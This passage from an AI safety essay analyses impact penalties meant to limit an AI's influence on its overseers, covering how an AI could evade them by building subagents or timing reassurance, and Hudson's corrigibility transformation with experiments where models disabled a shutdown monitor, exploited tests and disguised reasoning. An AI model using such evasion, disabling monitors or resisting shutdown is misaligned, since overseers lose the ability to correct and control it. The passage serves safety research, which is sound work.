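Stuart Armstrong's *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020) traces the problem to how the penalty measures impact, rather than to the stepwise baseline, which had seemed responsible because it starts afresh every turn. The penalty depends on the best the agent could achieve with its available actions, so the agent can change the penalty by removing some of them. If a penalty depends only on the previous and current states of the world, it is an ordinary reward function, and the agent has no reason to restrict its future actions. This holds for both stepwise and fixed baselines.

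A rule on p meets that condition, because p describes what the overseers would decide rather than what the AI could achieve. An AI that blocked its own access to a server would gain nothing under the rule unless the restriction reassured the overseers, in which case the rule would count the resulting fall in p. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* suggests forecasting with the AI's current policy instead of inaction. The condition can fail if designers do this, because the AI could then change the forecast by committing to act differently later.

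Armstrong added that his distinction is partly a matter of notation. Instead of removing "go south" from the list of actions, we can describe a world in which going south does nothing. The penalty then depends only on states, yet the robot has the same reason to block itself.

The corresponding trick for p is to change what happens when the AI does nothing. The switch to monthly reviews does this, although the AI keeps all its options. Rules that compare p only one step ahead miss most of the effect, and so does Nayebi's condition C2.

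### Subagents

An AI can also leave its baseline intact and have another system influence its overseers. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that the stepwise inaction baseline never penalizes doing nothing, so an agent could build a subagent, a second system that pursues the same goal, and do nothing from then on. The subagent could then act without penalty. Without rollouts, this strategy can get around every impact measure.

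With the initial inaction baseline, whether the agent gains from a subagent depends on whether the measure refers to the agent itself. Attainable utility does, because it measures what this particular agent could achieve. A non-indexical measure describes the world without reference to the agent, so a change counts the same whoever causes it, and the agent gains nothing from the subagent. The quantity p is non-indexical because it falls whether the AI or its subagent persuades the overseers.

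Suppose in step 1 the AI sets up an automatic reporting tool that lowers p by 0.01 at every later step. After step 20, p is 0.11.

| Baseline | What the rule counts |
|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | Nothing |
| Stepwise inaction, rollouts to step 20 | 0.19 at step 1 |
| Initial inaction | A deviation that grows to 0.19 |

Rollouts expose the tool as soon as the AI creates it, if the evaluator can predict what it will do. Commenters on the post disagreed about how far this helps. One argued that designers would not need to recognise subagents, because the penalty for creating one would reflect whatever it did later. Stuart Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, considered the general problem of identifying subagents unsolved. He also objected that the penalty for creating one might be smaller than the penalty for other actions, since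 a subagent can control its effects very finely and the penalty is zero once it exists.

His concern about identification matters little for p, but his concern about fine control still applies. If the evaluator compares only the final values of p, a subagent could keep the overseers calm from step 5 to step 19 and let p recover by step 20. The deviation at step 1 would then be zero. Averaging the deviation over all later steps would reveal the influence, although the brief recovery would lower the average slightly.

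An AI can also get round the cap on gross influence by building a subagent, because the cap then limits only the net influence of the subagent's actions. In the dashboard example, an AI that takes the dashboard offline and then turns it back on has a gross influence of 0.16 under full rollouts. If it builds a subagent to do both, p ends where it would have been anyway, and the rule counts no influence. That is harmless here, but the rule would also count none if the subagent reported a fault and then reassured the overseers.

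### Removing the incentive instead

All these rules leave the AI with a reason to influence its overseers and are meant only to limit how it acts on that reason. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to remove that reason and uses no baseline for influence. The agent can refuse shutdown requests without penalty. Its reward for an action is the total reward it would expect if it refused all such requests, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them. It receives this reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out, and it optimizes only for the immediate reward.

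Under the original reward, the AI that expects 10 points for finishing its task would give up one of them to send a reassuring message. Under Hudson's reward, leaving the overseers alone is worth 10 + δ, while sending the message or using the same effort to provoke a shutdown is worth only 9 + δ. The AI therefore leaves the overseers alone and accepts the shutdown if it comes.

The argument relies on the AI having to sacrifice some value to influence its overseers. Hudson notes that the method doesn't strictly discourage an action that prevents a shutdown request without such a sacrifice. In the drift case, the AI might choose between two equally useful reports, one of which makes its overseers less inclined to shut it down. Both have the same value under Hudson's reward, so the AI no longer prefers the more reassuring one, but it could still send it. Hudson also warns that an AI may prevent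 a shutdown as an unintended side effect.

Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected that they planned to do this. When Hudson also told them that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1.0%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. The monitor was a language model, so the test didn't measure whether the models would try to change a person's mind.
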